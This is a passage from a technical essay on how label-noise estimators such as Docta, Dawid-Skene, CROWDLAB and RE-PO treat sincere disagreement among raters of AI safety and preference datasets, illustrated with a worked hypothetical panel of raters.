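| Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 81.9% | 12.36% |
| Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 15.11% |

A population of careful, sincere raters thus gets a credibility score between those of two real safety datasets.

Docta flags fewer labels than it estimates to be wrong. For BeaverTails, its matrix implies a noise rate between 11.1% and 15.4%, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe items, but it flagged only about half that many labels. The gap is wider for SafeRLHF and narrower for Red-Team. Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative. The often-quoted 6.16% is the average share of labels flagged, which is much lower than the noise rates implied by Docta's matrices.

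Those matrices aren't always plausible. For toxicity in the Civil Comments data, the two estimated error rates are 29.7% and 22.7%. With error rates that high, more than a fifth of all comments would be labeled "toxic" even if none of them were toxic, but only about 14% have that label. Either the equations fit poorly or the estimate comes from a sample with a different mix of comments. In both cases, reading the matrix as the error rates of the full dataset would be a mistake.

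The BeaverTails estimate is more plausible, but it could reflect ordinary disagreement. If two raters independently mislabeled 11% to 15% of items, they would disagree on about 20% to 26% of items. Oesterling and colleagues had several language models label BeaverTails and found that pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples, and they expect people to disagree more. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites several analyses in which most disagreement between raters came from systematic causes, such as ambiguity and context, rather than carelessness. Much of what Docta counts as error here probably has the same causes.

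Some of the remaining "errors" come from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. Civil Comments records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues labeled a comment toxic if that share was above 0.3. A comment that 35% of raters found toxic is therefore labeled "toxic" even though most raters disagreed. If Docta flags that label, the cause may be the cutoff rather than a rater's mistake.

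The Red-Team labels have a similar problem. Raters scored whole conversations for harm, but Zhu and colleagues also split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. In one exchange labeled "harmful" this way, the user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help they need. Docta suggested "harmless", which is reasonable, but the rater hadn't judged that exchange on its own.

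### A dataset that looks like coin flips

The Harmless result is the clearest case of an error rate that has little to do with the raters. The dataset is the part of HH-RLHF about harm, which contains more than 42,000 pairs of conversations and records which one in each pair the rater found less harmful. To get one label per item, Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labeled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". They also added the assistant's last responses as separate items with the same labels, because most pairs differ only in those responses.

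The estimated matrix is almost exactly 50/50, which means that a harmful conversation was about as likely to be labeled "harmless" as "harmful". Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to splitting the pairs into separate conversations. Both conversations in a pair can be harmful, but one of them still gets the label "harmless".

The split can also label a harmless response "harmful". In one pair, the user asks whom they can steal money from. One response says it is better to earn money, and the other says that taking money without permission isn't allowed. Neither is harmful, but one of them has to get that label after the split. The rater was originally asked which response was worse, and may have answered correctly. The error arose when the researchers turned that comparison into a separate label for each conversation.

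Splitting also breaks the assumption of independent errors. The two halves of a pair share most of their text, so they will often be each other's nearest neighbors, but they always have opposite labels. When half of all labels are "harmful", the equations require two neighbors to both be labeled "harmful" at least 25% of the time, but the two halves of a pair never are. The closest fit the equations allow is the 50/50 matrix, in which the recorded label is unrelated to the latent one. Splitting would push the estimate toward that matrix even if every rater had chosen correctly.

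A 50/50 matrix also violates the condition that both error rates be below 50%. Half the labels would be "harmful" whether 10% or 90% of the conversations were latently harmful, so $p$ is not identifiable. After Docta's corrections, the estimated error rates fell to about 23% and credibility rose to 76.7%. Zhu and colleagues say the cleaning made the matrix identifiable. But the corrections make neighbors agree more often whether or not the new labels are right, so the new estimates don't show that those labels are accurate. When the researchers kept the pairs whole, Docta flagged only 5.4% of them.

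### When similar wording doesn't mean similar harm

The assumption that neighbors share a latent label can hold almost perfectly for images. Zhu and colleagues checked it on the CIFAR photographs in the 2021 paper that introduced the equations. With features from a model trained on clean labels, more than 99.8% of images were in the same class as both of their nearest neighbors. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, that share fell to between 65% and 80%.

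Docta's pretrained encoder doesn't learn from the noisy labels, so it avoids that problem. But instructions for hacking an account and a refusal to give them can share most of their words, and an encoder that groups texts by topic may place them close together. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* warns that SimiFeat is sensitive to the choice of encoder and distance measure.

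*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested how well an encoder detects differences in stance. Given a text, the encoder had to pick which of two others expressed the same preference, when the wrong option was similar in meaning but took the opposite stance. On the hard cases, an off-the-shelf encoder was correct 48.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on examples of this task raised that to 80%. Docta's encoder is different but also off-the-shelf.

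Mismatched neighbors produce apparent rating errors even when raters make none. Suppose all raters agreed that kind A is unsafe and kind B is safe, and none made a mistake, but each neighbor had a 10% chance of being the other kind. The equations would still give error rates of roughly 5% to 7%.

Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Beyond Images*, tested the estimates on text by adding known amounts of label noise. When they flipped about 11% of the labels on Jigsaw's toxic comments, the estimated error rates were off by 14 percentage points on average, more than the noise they had added. When they flipped 40%, the estimates were off by only 5 points. For Yelp reviews, which have five possible star ratings, the estimates were off by 19 to 41 points. They suggest that uninformative words distort the measure of similarity. Giving less weight to the parts of the embedding that carry little information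 about the labels reduced the 14-point error to about 10.

They also suggest that the original labels were already noisy, so the method was partly detecting noise they hadn't added. That would explain why the gap shrinks as they add more. For toxic comments and star ratings, though, the existing "noise" presumably includes differences of opinion, so even this test has no fully reliable record of which labels are wrong.

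Some of Docta's published examples show it changing reasonable labels. In one SafeRLHF item, the user asks how vaccines cause autism. The response attributes autism to preservatives and the immune system, and only in its last sentence says that there is no proven evidence of a causal link. Docta changed the recorded label from "unsafe" to "safe". The rater had good reason to object, because most of the response explains a false claim. Docta may have flagged the label because the response reads like ordinary medical information, which is usually safe.

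In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that Docta and other neighbor-based methods struggle near the boundary between classes, where similar items can legitimately have different labels. Much of the disagreement in safety data is likely to be near that boundary. For example, two answers about picking locks may differ only in how much detail they give, and a careful rater could accept one and reject the other.

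The method can also miss real errors when similar items attract the same mistake. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) studied this in labels from language models and found that the effect was largest where mistakes were concentrated among similar items. Human raters can produce the same pattern. Some DICES raters misread the task and judged the user's words along with the chatbot's. If most raters did this, they would tend to label similar conversations with abusive users "unsafe". Neighboring items would then have matching labels, and Docta would report few of the many errors.

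## What several ratings of the same item can reveal

Docta treats the labels of similar items as extra ratings of one item, so it makes mistakes when similarly worded items differ in harm. A company can avoid that problem by paying several people to rate the same response. Decades ago, statisticians worked out the conditions under which such data determine how often each rater is wrong. They call a quantity identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data would allow only one value for it. For error rates, one of those assumptions is that every item has a latent label.

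### Why one or two ratings are not enough

Let $p$ again be the share of responses that are latently unsafe, $a$ the probability that a rater calls a latently safe response "unsafe", and $b$ the probability that a rater calls a latently unsafe response "unsafe". The share of "unsafe" ratings is then

$$q = (1-p)a + pb$$

With one rating for each of its 1,000 responses, the hypothetical company knows only that $q$ is 45%. That gives it one equation with three unknowns, and very different values fit equally well:

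| Latently unsafe responses | Safe responses rated "unsafe" | Unsafe responses rated "safe" | Noise rate | Ratings of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 450 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 450 |
| 25% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 450 |

More responses would measure $q$ more precisely without ruling out any of these rows.

Adding a classifier's score for each item isn't enough to determine the raters' error rate either. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give an example in which the share of positive ratings rises with the score $z$ as $0.35 + 0.3z$. Raters who err on 20% of the items in each class would produce that line, but so would raters who err on 10%, if the latently positive items were spread slightly differently across the scores. Confident learning can estimate the error rate from one rating per item because it also assumes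 that an item's text determines its latent label.

A second rating of each item helps, but not enough to determine each rater's error rate. Suppose half the responses are latently unsafe, and one rater is wrong 20% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, we expect both to say "unsafe" 310 times, both to say "safe" 310 times, and each to be the only one who says "unsafe" 190 times. Raters who are wrong 10% and 35% of the time would produce the same expected counts. Hanada and Futami show that a continuum of such pairs of error rates fits the same counts.

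In all these cases the two raters agree 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between researchers and raters that Bai and colleagues reported. We can therefore infer little from such a figure about who makes the mistakes.

### Two ways to identify the error rates

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found one solution for medical tests in 1980. Doctors with two imperfect tests and no perfect one can give both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Hanada and Futami apply this to raters by splitting the items into two groups, such as those a classifier scores high and those it scores low. The share of latently unsafe items must differ between the groups, but nobody needs to know what it is in either one.

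We write $p_g$ for that share in group $g$. In each group, we observe three frequencies: how often rater 1 says "unsafe", how often rater 2 does, and how often both do.

$$q_{1,g} = (1-p_g)a_1 + p_g b_1$$
$$q_{2,g} = (1-p_g)a_2 + p_g b_2$$
$$q_{12,g} = (1-p_g)a_1a_2 + p_g b_1b_2$$

Two groups give six equations. The unknowns are also six, namely two error rates for each rater and one share for each group.

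The invented population shows how the solution works. Suppose the company sorts its responses into two groups of 500, with 100 kind A responses in the first group and 400 in the second. Two randomly chosen people rate each response, so both ratings have the same $a$ and $b$. In the first group, 24% of ratings are "unsafe", and both ratings are "unsafe" for 13.6% of responses. Unrelated ratings would coincide only 5.76% of the time ($0.24^2$), so the excess is 7.84 percentage points. In the second group, 66% of ratings are "unsafe", both are for 51.4% of responses, and the excess is again 7.84 points. Under the model, this excess equals $(q-a)(b-q)$, which gives

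$$(0.24-a)(b-0.24) = 0.0784$$
$$(0.66-a)(b-0.66) = 0.0784$$

The only solution with $a$ below $b$ is $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$. The company would conclude that raters mislabel 10% of safe responses and 20% of unsafe ones, even though no rater made a mistake.

The method also requires each rater to have the same error rates in both groups. This is doubtful for opinions, since the two groups will often differ in topic, and a person can be strict about drug advice and relaxed about jokes. The estimates become unstable when the two groups have similar shares of unsafe items. And because the method uses all six equations to solve for six unknowns, none are left to test the assumptions.

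The other solution is a third rater, which removes the need for groups. Let $d_j = b_j - a_j$, the gap between how often rater $j$ says "unsafe" about latently unsafe and latently safe items. A rater is informative if this gap isn't zero. Let $C_{jk}$ be the covariance of two raters' answers, which is the excess calculated above, and let $T$ be its three-way counterpart, the average product of the three raters' deviations from their own averages. If errors are independent given the latent label, then

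$$C_{jk} = p(1-p)\,d_j d_k$$
$$T = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$$
$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 4$$

The gaps cancel in the last line, leaving two possible values, $p$ and $1-p$. Choosing between them requires further information, such as an assumption that the first rater does better than chance. The sign of $T$ then determines which value is right, the covariances give the gaps, and each rater's average gives $a_j$ and $b_j$. When three randomly chosen people rate each of the company's responses, every covariance is 0.1225 and $T$ is zero, so the solution is again $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$.

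*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) questioned whether an earlier version of the three-rater result still holds when two raters have identical error rates. This example, in which all three ratings have the same error rates, shows that it does hold with two classes.

Three raters give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, so again no frequencies are left over for a test. Adding a fourth rater raises the totals to 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, which makes some checks possible.

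### The Dawid-Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published the standard model for such data a year before Hui and Walter, in 1979. It gives every rater their own transition matrix and assumes that, given an item's latent label, the raters' errors are independent. With two labels and $r_{ij} = 1$ when rater $j$ calls item $i$ "unsafe", the probability of the ratings on item $i$ is

$$(1-p)\prod_j a_j^{r_{ij}}(1-a_j)^{1-r_{ij}} + p\prod_j b_j^{r_{ij}}(1-b_j)^{1-r_{ij}}$$

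If we knew the latent labels, we could count each rater's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the likely latent labels. Since we know neither, the usual procedure alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at $\gamma_i$, the probability that item $i$ is latently unsafe, such as the share of its raters who said so.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and estimate the rates from them. The new $p$ is the average of $\gamma_i$, and for each rater
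$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\gamma_i)\,r_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-\gamma_i)} \qquad b_j = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\, r_{ij}}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$
3. Use the new rates to recalculate each $\gamma_i$ by Bayes' rule. It is the second term of the probability above divided by the sum of both terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. No round can worsen the model's fit to the data, but Hanada and Futami warn that the algorithm may settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so people run it from several starting points.

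The model improves on a majority vote by giving more weight to reliable raters. Suppose half of all responses are latently unsafe. Two raters who are each wrong 35% of the time call a response "safe", and a third who is wrong 5% of the time calls it "unsafe". The majority vote is "safe", but the model gives an 85% probability that the response is unsafe.

Dawid-Skene works well when rater errors fit its assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial and did worse than chance. With five ratings per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the correct labels and majority vote recovered 87.3%. Replacing the adversarial raters with mediocre ones cut Dawid-Skene's advantage to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters erred more on one class than on the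 other, because majority vote can't correct for that imbalance.

Hanada and Futami used estimated error rates to adjust a classifier's probabilities to match the frequencies of the latent labels. On ACSIncome, a dataset about people's incomes, they simulated raters who flipped the original labels at random. Before adjustment, the classifiers' probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting them to fit the noisy labels raised the error to 9.2 points, while accounting for the estimated error rates reduced it to 0.8.

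They then tested the correction on photographs from CIFAR-10N, where three people had labeled each image and their errors might not have been independent. When the question was whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle, the correction again improved the probabilities, judged by the reference labels. This is better evidence than a simulation, but hardly anyone would dispute the answer to that question.

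### Adding a classifier with CROWDLAB

Dawid-Skene doesn't use the content of the items, and it has to estimate a full transition matrix for each rater, which is hard when a rater has labeled only a few items. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) adds a classifier and estimates much less about each rater.

They train the classifier on the majority-vote labels, with cross-validation as in confident learning. CROWDLAB then averages the classifier's predicted probabilities with the raters' answers:

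$$\hat p(x) = \frac{w_M\,\hat p_M(x) + \sum_j w_j\,\hat p_j(x)}{w_M + \sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\hat p_M(x)$ is the classifier's prediction. Each rater's answer becomes a prediction $\hat p_j(x)$ that gives probability $P$ to the label they chose and divides the rest among the other labels. $P$ is the same for every rater and equals the average share of raters who agree with the majority vote.

The weight of a rater depends on $s_j$, how often they agree with other people who rated the same items:

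$$w_j = 1 - \frac{1-s_j}{1-A}$$

$A$ is the accuracy, measured against the majority vote, of a baseline that gives every item the most common label. A rater who always agrees with the others has a weight of 1, and one whose agreement rate is $A$ has a weight of 0. The classifier's weight $w_M$ uses the same formula with its accuracy in place of $s_j$, and the result is multiplied by the square root of the average number of ratings per item.

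The label with the highest combined probability becomes the consensus. Each rater's score is a weighted average of two numbers: the mean combined probability of their labels and the share of those labels that match the consensus.

Goh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, using the original CIFAR-10 labels as the answer key. They ranked the majority-vote labels from most to least suspect and calculated the lift, which is how many times more likely the top 100 were to be wrong than labels picked at random. These are the results with the better of their two classifiers:

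| Ratings per photograph | Rater agreement | Dawid-Skene | Classifier alone | CROWDLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one, mostly from the least accurate raters | 6.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| One to five | 7.6 | 20.1 | 29.3 | 32.0 |
| About 50 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 21.1 | 48.7 |

CROWDLAB beats Dawid-Skene in every row. But with few ratings, the classifier alone does about as well, and with 50 ratings per photograph, counting how many people agree does better than Dawid-Skene. A version of CROWDLAB that weighted all raters equally did almost as well as the full version. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the classifier and from accounting for how many ratings an item has, rather than from estimating each rater's reliability.

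The photographs have a reference label that doesn't depend on the raters. Without one, a classifier trained on the majority vote can repeat the majority's mistakes and appear to confirm them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would agree with them on 90% of items. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time would also agree on 90% if it copied every human mistake and made its own mistakes on another 10% of items.

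### Ten sincere raters

Now suppose the company hires ten people and has each of them rate all 1,000 responses. The invented population specifies how many people object to each kind of response, but not whether the same people object to both. Suppose that everyone who finds kind A safe also finds kind B safe. A panel with the same proportions as the population then has seven people who object only to kind A, two tolerant people who object to neither kind, and one strict person who objects to both.

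Dawid-Skene fits these ratings perfectly by assigning the latent label "unsafe" to kind A and "safe" to kind B. The two tolerant raters are then wrong about all 500 kind A responses, and the strict rater is wrong about all 500 kind B responses. That makes 1,500 errors in 10,000 ratings, a noise rate of 15%.

Each rater's Dawid-Skene score in the table is the average of their estimated accuracy on the two classes, the same score Goh and colleagues use. The CROWDLAB columns assume a classifier that predicts the majority vote perfectly.

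| Raters | Kind A | Kind B | Dawid-Skene score | CROWDLAB weight | CROWDLAB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven in the majority | "unsafe" | "safe" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Two tolerant | "safe" | "safe" | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| One strict | "unsafe" | "unsafe" | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.50 |

A rater who flipped a coin would get a Dawid-Skene score of 0.50. CROWDLAB leaves the tolerant raters out of the consensus and gives the strict rater a negative weight, so under the published formula an "unsafe" rating from the strict rater makes "unsafe" slightly less likely.

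If a careless worker who clicks "safe" on everything without reading replaced one of the tolerant raters, none of the 10,000 ratings would change, because the tolerant rater also labeled everything "safe". Any method that uses only the ratings and the texts must therefore give both the same score. A rule that removes people for giving every item the same label, like the one used for DICES, would remove both.

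The panel also shows why higher agreement is weak evidence of better data. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes et al., 2025) describes a project on Chinese news in which researchers replaced a rater who had low reliability scores with an existing rater who had high ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.396 to 0.465. Cook and colleagues treat this as a sign of better data, and the replaced rater may well have been careless. But if the company replaced one tolerant rater with another member of the majority, agreement between pairs of raters would rise from 72% to 80%, even though its data would describe the public less accurately.

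### When raters who share a view err together

The independence assumption holds in this panel, so the problem has another cause. Each rater's answer depends only on the kind of response, so once the model has sorted the responses by kind, one rater's answer gives no further information about another's. Real disagreements rarely depend on the kind of response alone.

*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states that independence requires a rater's errors not to depend on anything in the text. It calls this assumption reasonable when mistakes are random, and uses the tone of congressional speeches on immigration to show how it can fail. This could happen if raters who support a policy all hear a speech as measured while the policy's opponents hear the same speech as hostile.

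Suppose three people rate 1,000 comments under guidelines that class ethnic insults as unsafe. All three call 500 harmless comments "safe" and 300 threats "unsafe". The other 200 comments are insulting jokes about an ethnic group to which the third rater belongs. The first two raters take them for friendly teasing and mark them "safe", while the third marks them "unsafe". This is how the raters do under the guidelines and according to Dawid-Skene:

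| | Unsafe comments missed, by the guidelines | Safe comments rated "unsafe", by the guidelines | Unsafe comments missed, by Dawid-Skene | Safe comments rated "unsafe", by Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second raters | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Third rater | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |

The model infers that the jokes' true label is "safe", so it attributes mistakes only to the rater who applied the guidelines correctly. It also reproduces every frequency in the data exactly, and the three-rater equations have no other solution if we assume that the first rater does better than chance. The company therefore couldn't detect the error from the ratings alone.

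Adding raters would reveal the problem but not solve it. If six raters held the first view and three held the second, those three would all disagree with the model's labels on the same 200 comments. Independent errors would almost never produce that pattern, so a test of fit would detect it, but the best-fitting labels would still be those of the larger group.

In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) study images that carry several labels, such as "fish" and "water". They prove that three noisy labels are enough to identify the error rates of one of them if the other two are independent given that label's true value. Without that independence, three labels are not enough.

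Ratings of offensive text give good reason to doubt independence. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a model to predict how offensive individual raters would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.88 points when it used only the text, and 0.69 when it also used the raters' demographic details and their answers to questions about their experiences online. Random mistakes wouldn't vary with raters' backgrounds in this way.

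Some of that improvement may only reflect that certain raters are stricter about everything. Dawid-Skene can account for this by giving them different error rates, but it can't account for raters whose strictness depends on whom a comment is about. Fleisig and colleagues report that members of the group a comment targets often disagree with the majority of its raters, and they argue that these members are best placed to judge whether the comment is harmful.

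### If the majority's view is the target

A company could reply that it wants the majority's view. It has to either show or block each response, and following most people's judgment is a defensible rule. A rating is then noise whenever it goes against the majority, whether the rater was careless or sincere. By this standard, 15% is the correct noise rate for the invented population, and the tolerant raters' low scores correctly indicate that their answers are poor guides to what most people think. The scores still don't measure how carefully anyone worked.

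However, Dawid-Skene doesn't always recover the majority view. If 80% of people objected to kind A and 60% to kind B, the model would still assign kind B to the latent class "safe", the same mistake that confident learning made.

Counting votes avoids this problem but requires enough votes. With three randomly chosen raters, a response that 80% of people object to gets a majority vote of "unsafe" 90% of the time, but one that 60% object to gets it only 65% of the time.

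The majority vote also depends on who the raters are. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier findings that combined labels match the opinions of White raters more closely than those of Black raters, who are underrepresented in typical rater pools. Most users may not share the opinion of most raters, and none of the methods in this section can correct for leaving people out of the rater pool.

Resnick and colleagues go further and argue that a majority vote is usually the wrong standard for evaluating a classifier. They reject it when the question has no objective answer or when misjudging an obvious case is worse than misjudging a borderline one. They recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results. A classifier that calls kind A unsafe and kind B safe would score 100% against the majority vote but average 85% against individual raters, which is the highest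 average any classifier could reach. The missing 15% measures how much the raters disagree. Resnick and colleagues use "label noise" only for ratings that don't match the rater's own judgment, so the invented population has none.

If the target is the share of people who object, sincere minority ratings are part of what is being measured, and the remaining problem is collecting enough ratings to estimate that share. Kohli (2026) examined this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on the full spread of their answers predicted that spread better than one trained on the majority's answer. Ten raters per item were enough for 87% to 95% of this improvement, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 raters per item.

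Careless ratings still distort such a measurement, so the company has reason to look for them. Removing the two raters who called everything "safe" would raise the measured share of people who object to kind A from 80% to 100%. That would correct the measurement if the two had clicked without reading, but distort it if they had meant their ratings.

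## Applying these methods to preference data

Much of the data for training language models consists of preference pairs, and often only one person has voted on each pair. One vote is too few for the three-rater equations, and comparing neighbors is awkward when each item contains two responses. Most detectors for preference data instead follow the idea behind confident learning. They train a model on the recorded preferences, then look for records that conflict with its predictions. The model is usually a reward model, whose scores already imply a probability for each preference.

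### From a score gap to a confidence

Reward models turn scores into probabilities with the formula from the first section, known as the Bradley-Terry model and published in 1952. A detector can use the probability of the recorded preference, $c = 1/(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)})$, as its confidence in that preference. Here $r_w$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one, so $c$ depends only on the difference between them.

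| Score gap | People who prefer the higher-scored response | Contrary votes with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1.73 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

With a gap of 0.4, $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, so $c$ is 1/1.67, or 60%. If 100 people vote carefully and sincerely on such a pair, we expect about 40 of them to choose the response with the lower score. The model predicts those 40 votes, so they are not evidence of error.

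$c$ is a forecast of how people will vote. Treating it as the probability that a vote is *correct* assumes that one response is truly better and that everyone who chose the other made a mistake.

Small gaps seem to be common. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used the formula to filter pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, all written by a small language model and scored by a larger reward model. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the minimum confidence removed almost 20% of the pairs. Confidence in the higher-scored response is always at least 50%, so nearly a fifth of the pairs must have had confidence below 60%, which corresponds to a gap below about 0.4.

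Gao and colleagues' filter removed close calls rather than slips. When they flipped preferences at random, the share of flipped pairs stayed the same however strict the filter was, because a slip is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. The filter did lower the noise rate when simulated raters chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because that noise was concentrated in close calls and included no slips.

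The hypothetical company can turn its 1,000 responses into preference data by pairing each kind A response with a kind B response and asking one person per pair which is safer. In the ten-person panel from the previous section, seven people objected only to kind A, so they choose kind B. The other three see no difference but have to choose, so they pick at random. If the public has the same mix of views, kind B wins 425 of the 500 votes, or 85%, and a perfect reward model scores it 1.73 points higher than kind A. The 75 votes for kind A are not errors, because the people who cast them saw no difference between the responses.

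### An ensemble of ten reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find wrong preferences this way. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each the same pairs in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the ten results. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained to do the opposite.

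Two of their examples show a large and a small average gap. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the rater preferred a refusal to a reply that supplied one, and the average gap was 9.16. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about one person in 10,000 would prefer the other reply. Another user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. The average gap was 0.0027, which implies a nearly even split.

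The ensemble also gives a standard deviation, which measures disagreement between the models and was only 0.22 for the running example. When this value is low and the gap is near zero, all ten models predict that *people* will split about evenly. A detector based only on disagreement between models would therefore miss the pairs on which people disagree most.

To check the gaps, Wang and colleagues sorted a validation set by average gap, divided it into groups of 500 pairs, and had GPT-4 judge the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded preference on 95.6% of the pairs in the highest group, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of those in the lowest group. This suggests that very negative gaps mark unusual preferences. It is weaker evidence that those preferences are mistakes, because GPT-4 and the reward models may both reflect the majority's taste.

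The 25% figure is also compatible with a dataset that contains no errors. Suppose 75% of people preferred the same response in every pair, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. A perfect reward model would disagree with 25% of the votes. Two randomly chosen people would agree on 62.5% of pairs ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), almost exactly the 63% agreement between researchers and raters that Bai and colleagues reported for this dataset. Real gaps vary and real reward models make mistakes, so the raters may still have made errors, but these two figures alone aren't evidence that they did.

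Wang and colleagues called the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages incorrect and the next 20% ambiguous, and they tried reversing the preferences they considered incorrect. In the company's data, ten perfect models would all give a gap of −1.73 to the 75 votes for kind A. Reversing those votes would make the preference for kind B unanimous.

### RE-PO: estimating reliability and preferences together

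Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, replaced the yes-or-no flag with a probability that each recorded preference is right. They adapted the alternating procedure used for Dawid-Skene. RE-PO assumes that each pair has a latent "noise-free" preference, and that rater $k$ reports it with probability $\eta_k$, the rater's reliability. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the recorded preference before taking the rater into account. The method then alternates between two steps:

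1. Calculate the probability that the record matches the latent preference:
$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$
2. Retrain the model, giving weight $w$ to the recorded preference and $1-w$ to the opposite one. Set each rater's reliability to the average $w$ of their votes.

In practice, Cao and colleagues update both after each small batch of data. RE-PO also does not use a separate reward model, because it calculates $p$ from the language model it is training.

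Because of the reliability term, RE-PO discounts a reliable rater's vote only slightly when the gap is small. If a rater with 90% reliability votes against a gap of 0.4, then $p$ is 0.4 and $w$ is still 86%. The same rater's vote against a gap of 3 has a $w$ of only 31%. Once $w$ falls below 50%, RE-PO trains the model more on the opposite preference than on the recorded one.

One of RE-PO's low-confidence examples does look like an error. The prompt describes a South Korean film and asks for its category as a number from 1 to 14, with no other text. Both responses begin with the right number, 13, and then break the rule by adding an explanation. The rejected response stops there, while the chosen one goes on to invent further problems and gets several of them wrong. RE-PO gave this preference a confidence $w$ of 0.037. If the reliability were 90%, the model's estimated probability of anyone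 preferring the rambling answer would be only 0.4%. However, the prompt states what a good answer is, so the example doesn't show how RE-PO treats differences of taste.

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the reliability calculation leads to the correct value if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and aren't all 50%. For the company's 500 pairs, the proof is easy to follow. Now let $p$ be the model's probability that kind B is preferred. The share of votes for kind B must satisfy

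$$p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta) = 0.85$$

If we know that $p$ is 0.85, the only solution is $\eta = 1$. RE-PO would correctly estimate that nobody made an error, which none of the earlier methods did.

But the company doesn't know $p$, and RE-PO has to estimate it from the same votes. The equation also holds if everyone truly prefers kind B ($p = 1$) and the raters are 85% reliable. Many combinations in between fit too, so the answer depends on the starting guess. Suppose the model begins with no preference between the two kinds, and we repeat both steps in full until the numbers settle. Starting from a reliability of 75% gives a final estimate of 92%, starting from 90% gives 94%, and starting from 99% gives 99%. Cao and colleagues started from 90% in their main experiments, where the data didn't identify raters and they treated all votes as coming from one person.

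Knowing who cast each vote removes this ambiguity but gives the wrong answer. If each of the ten panel members voted on many pairs, the best fit would be $p = 1$, with a reliability of 100% for the seven who always choose kind B and 50% for the three who see no difference. The average reliability is 85%, which again implies a noise rate of 15%. Someone who clicked at random without reading would also score 50%. A sincere rater who consistently found crude jokes worse than drug advice would score close to zero, and RE-PO would treat their votes as evidence for the opposite preference.

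Cao and colleagues ran RE-PO on MultiPref, a preference dataset that identifies its 227 raters. They tried four starting values for rater reliability, between 80% and 99%. Each time, most raters received high reliability estimates, but some scored much lower. The researchers conclude that RE-PO finds noisy raters, but the low scores could equally belong to people with unusual tastes. Higher starting values also moved the main group of raters closer to 100%, as we would expect if the votes alone don't determine the overall level of reliability.

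RE-PO tracked the true reliability closely in an experiment that treated GPT-4o's preferences as correct and added random errors to them. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a more recent method for correcting noisy and ambiguous preferences, also uses artificial noise in its tests, randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 5% to 30% of pairs. These swaps resemble accidental mistakes much more than differences of opinion.

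### CleanRM: adding a few trusted labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that noisy labels alone generally can't identify a noise rate that varies from item to item. Their method therefore also uses a small set of trusted labels, which could come from expert checks or from asking several raters. It works with labels on single responses, and they leave preference pairs for future work.

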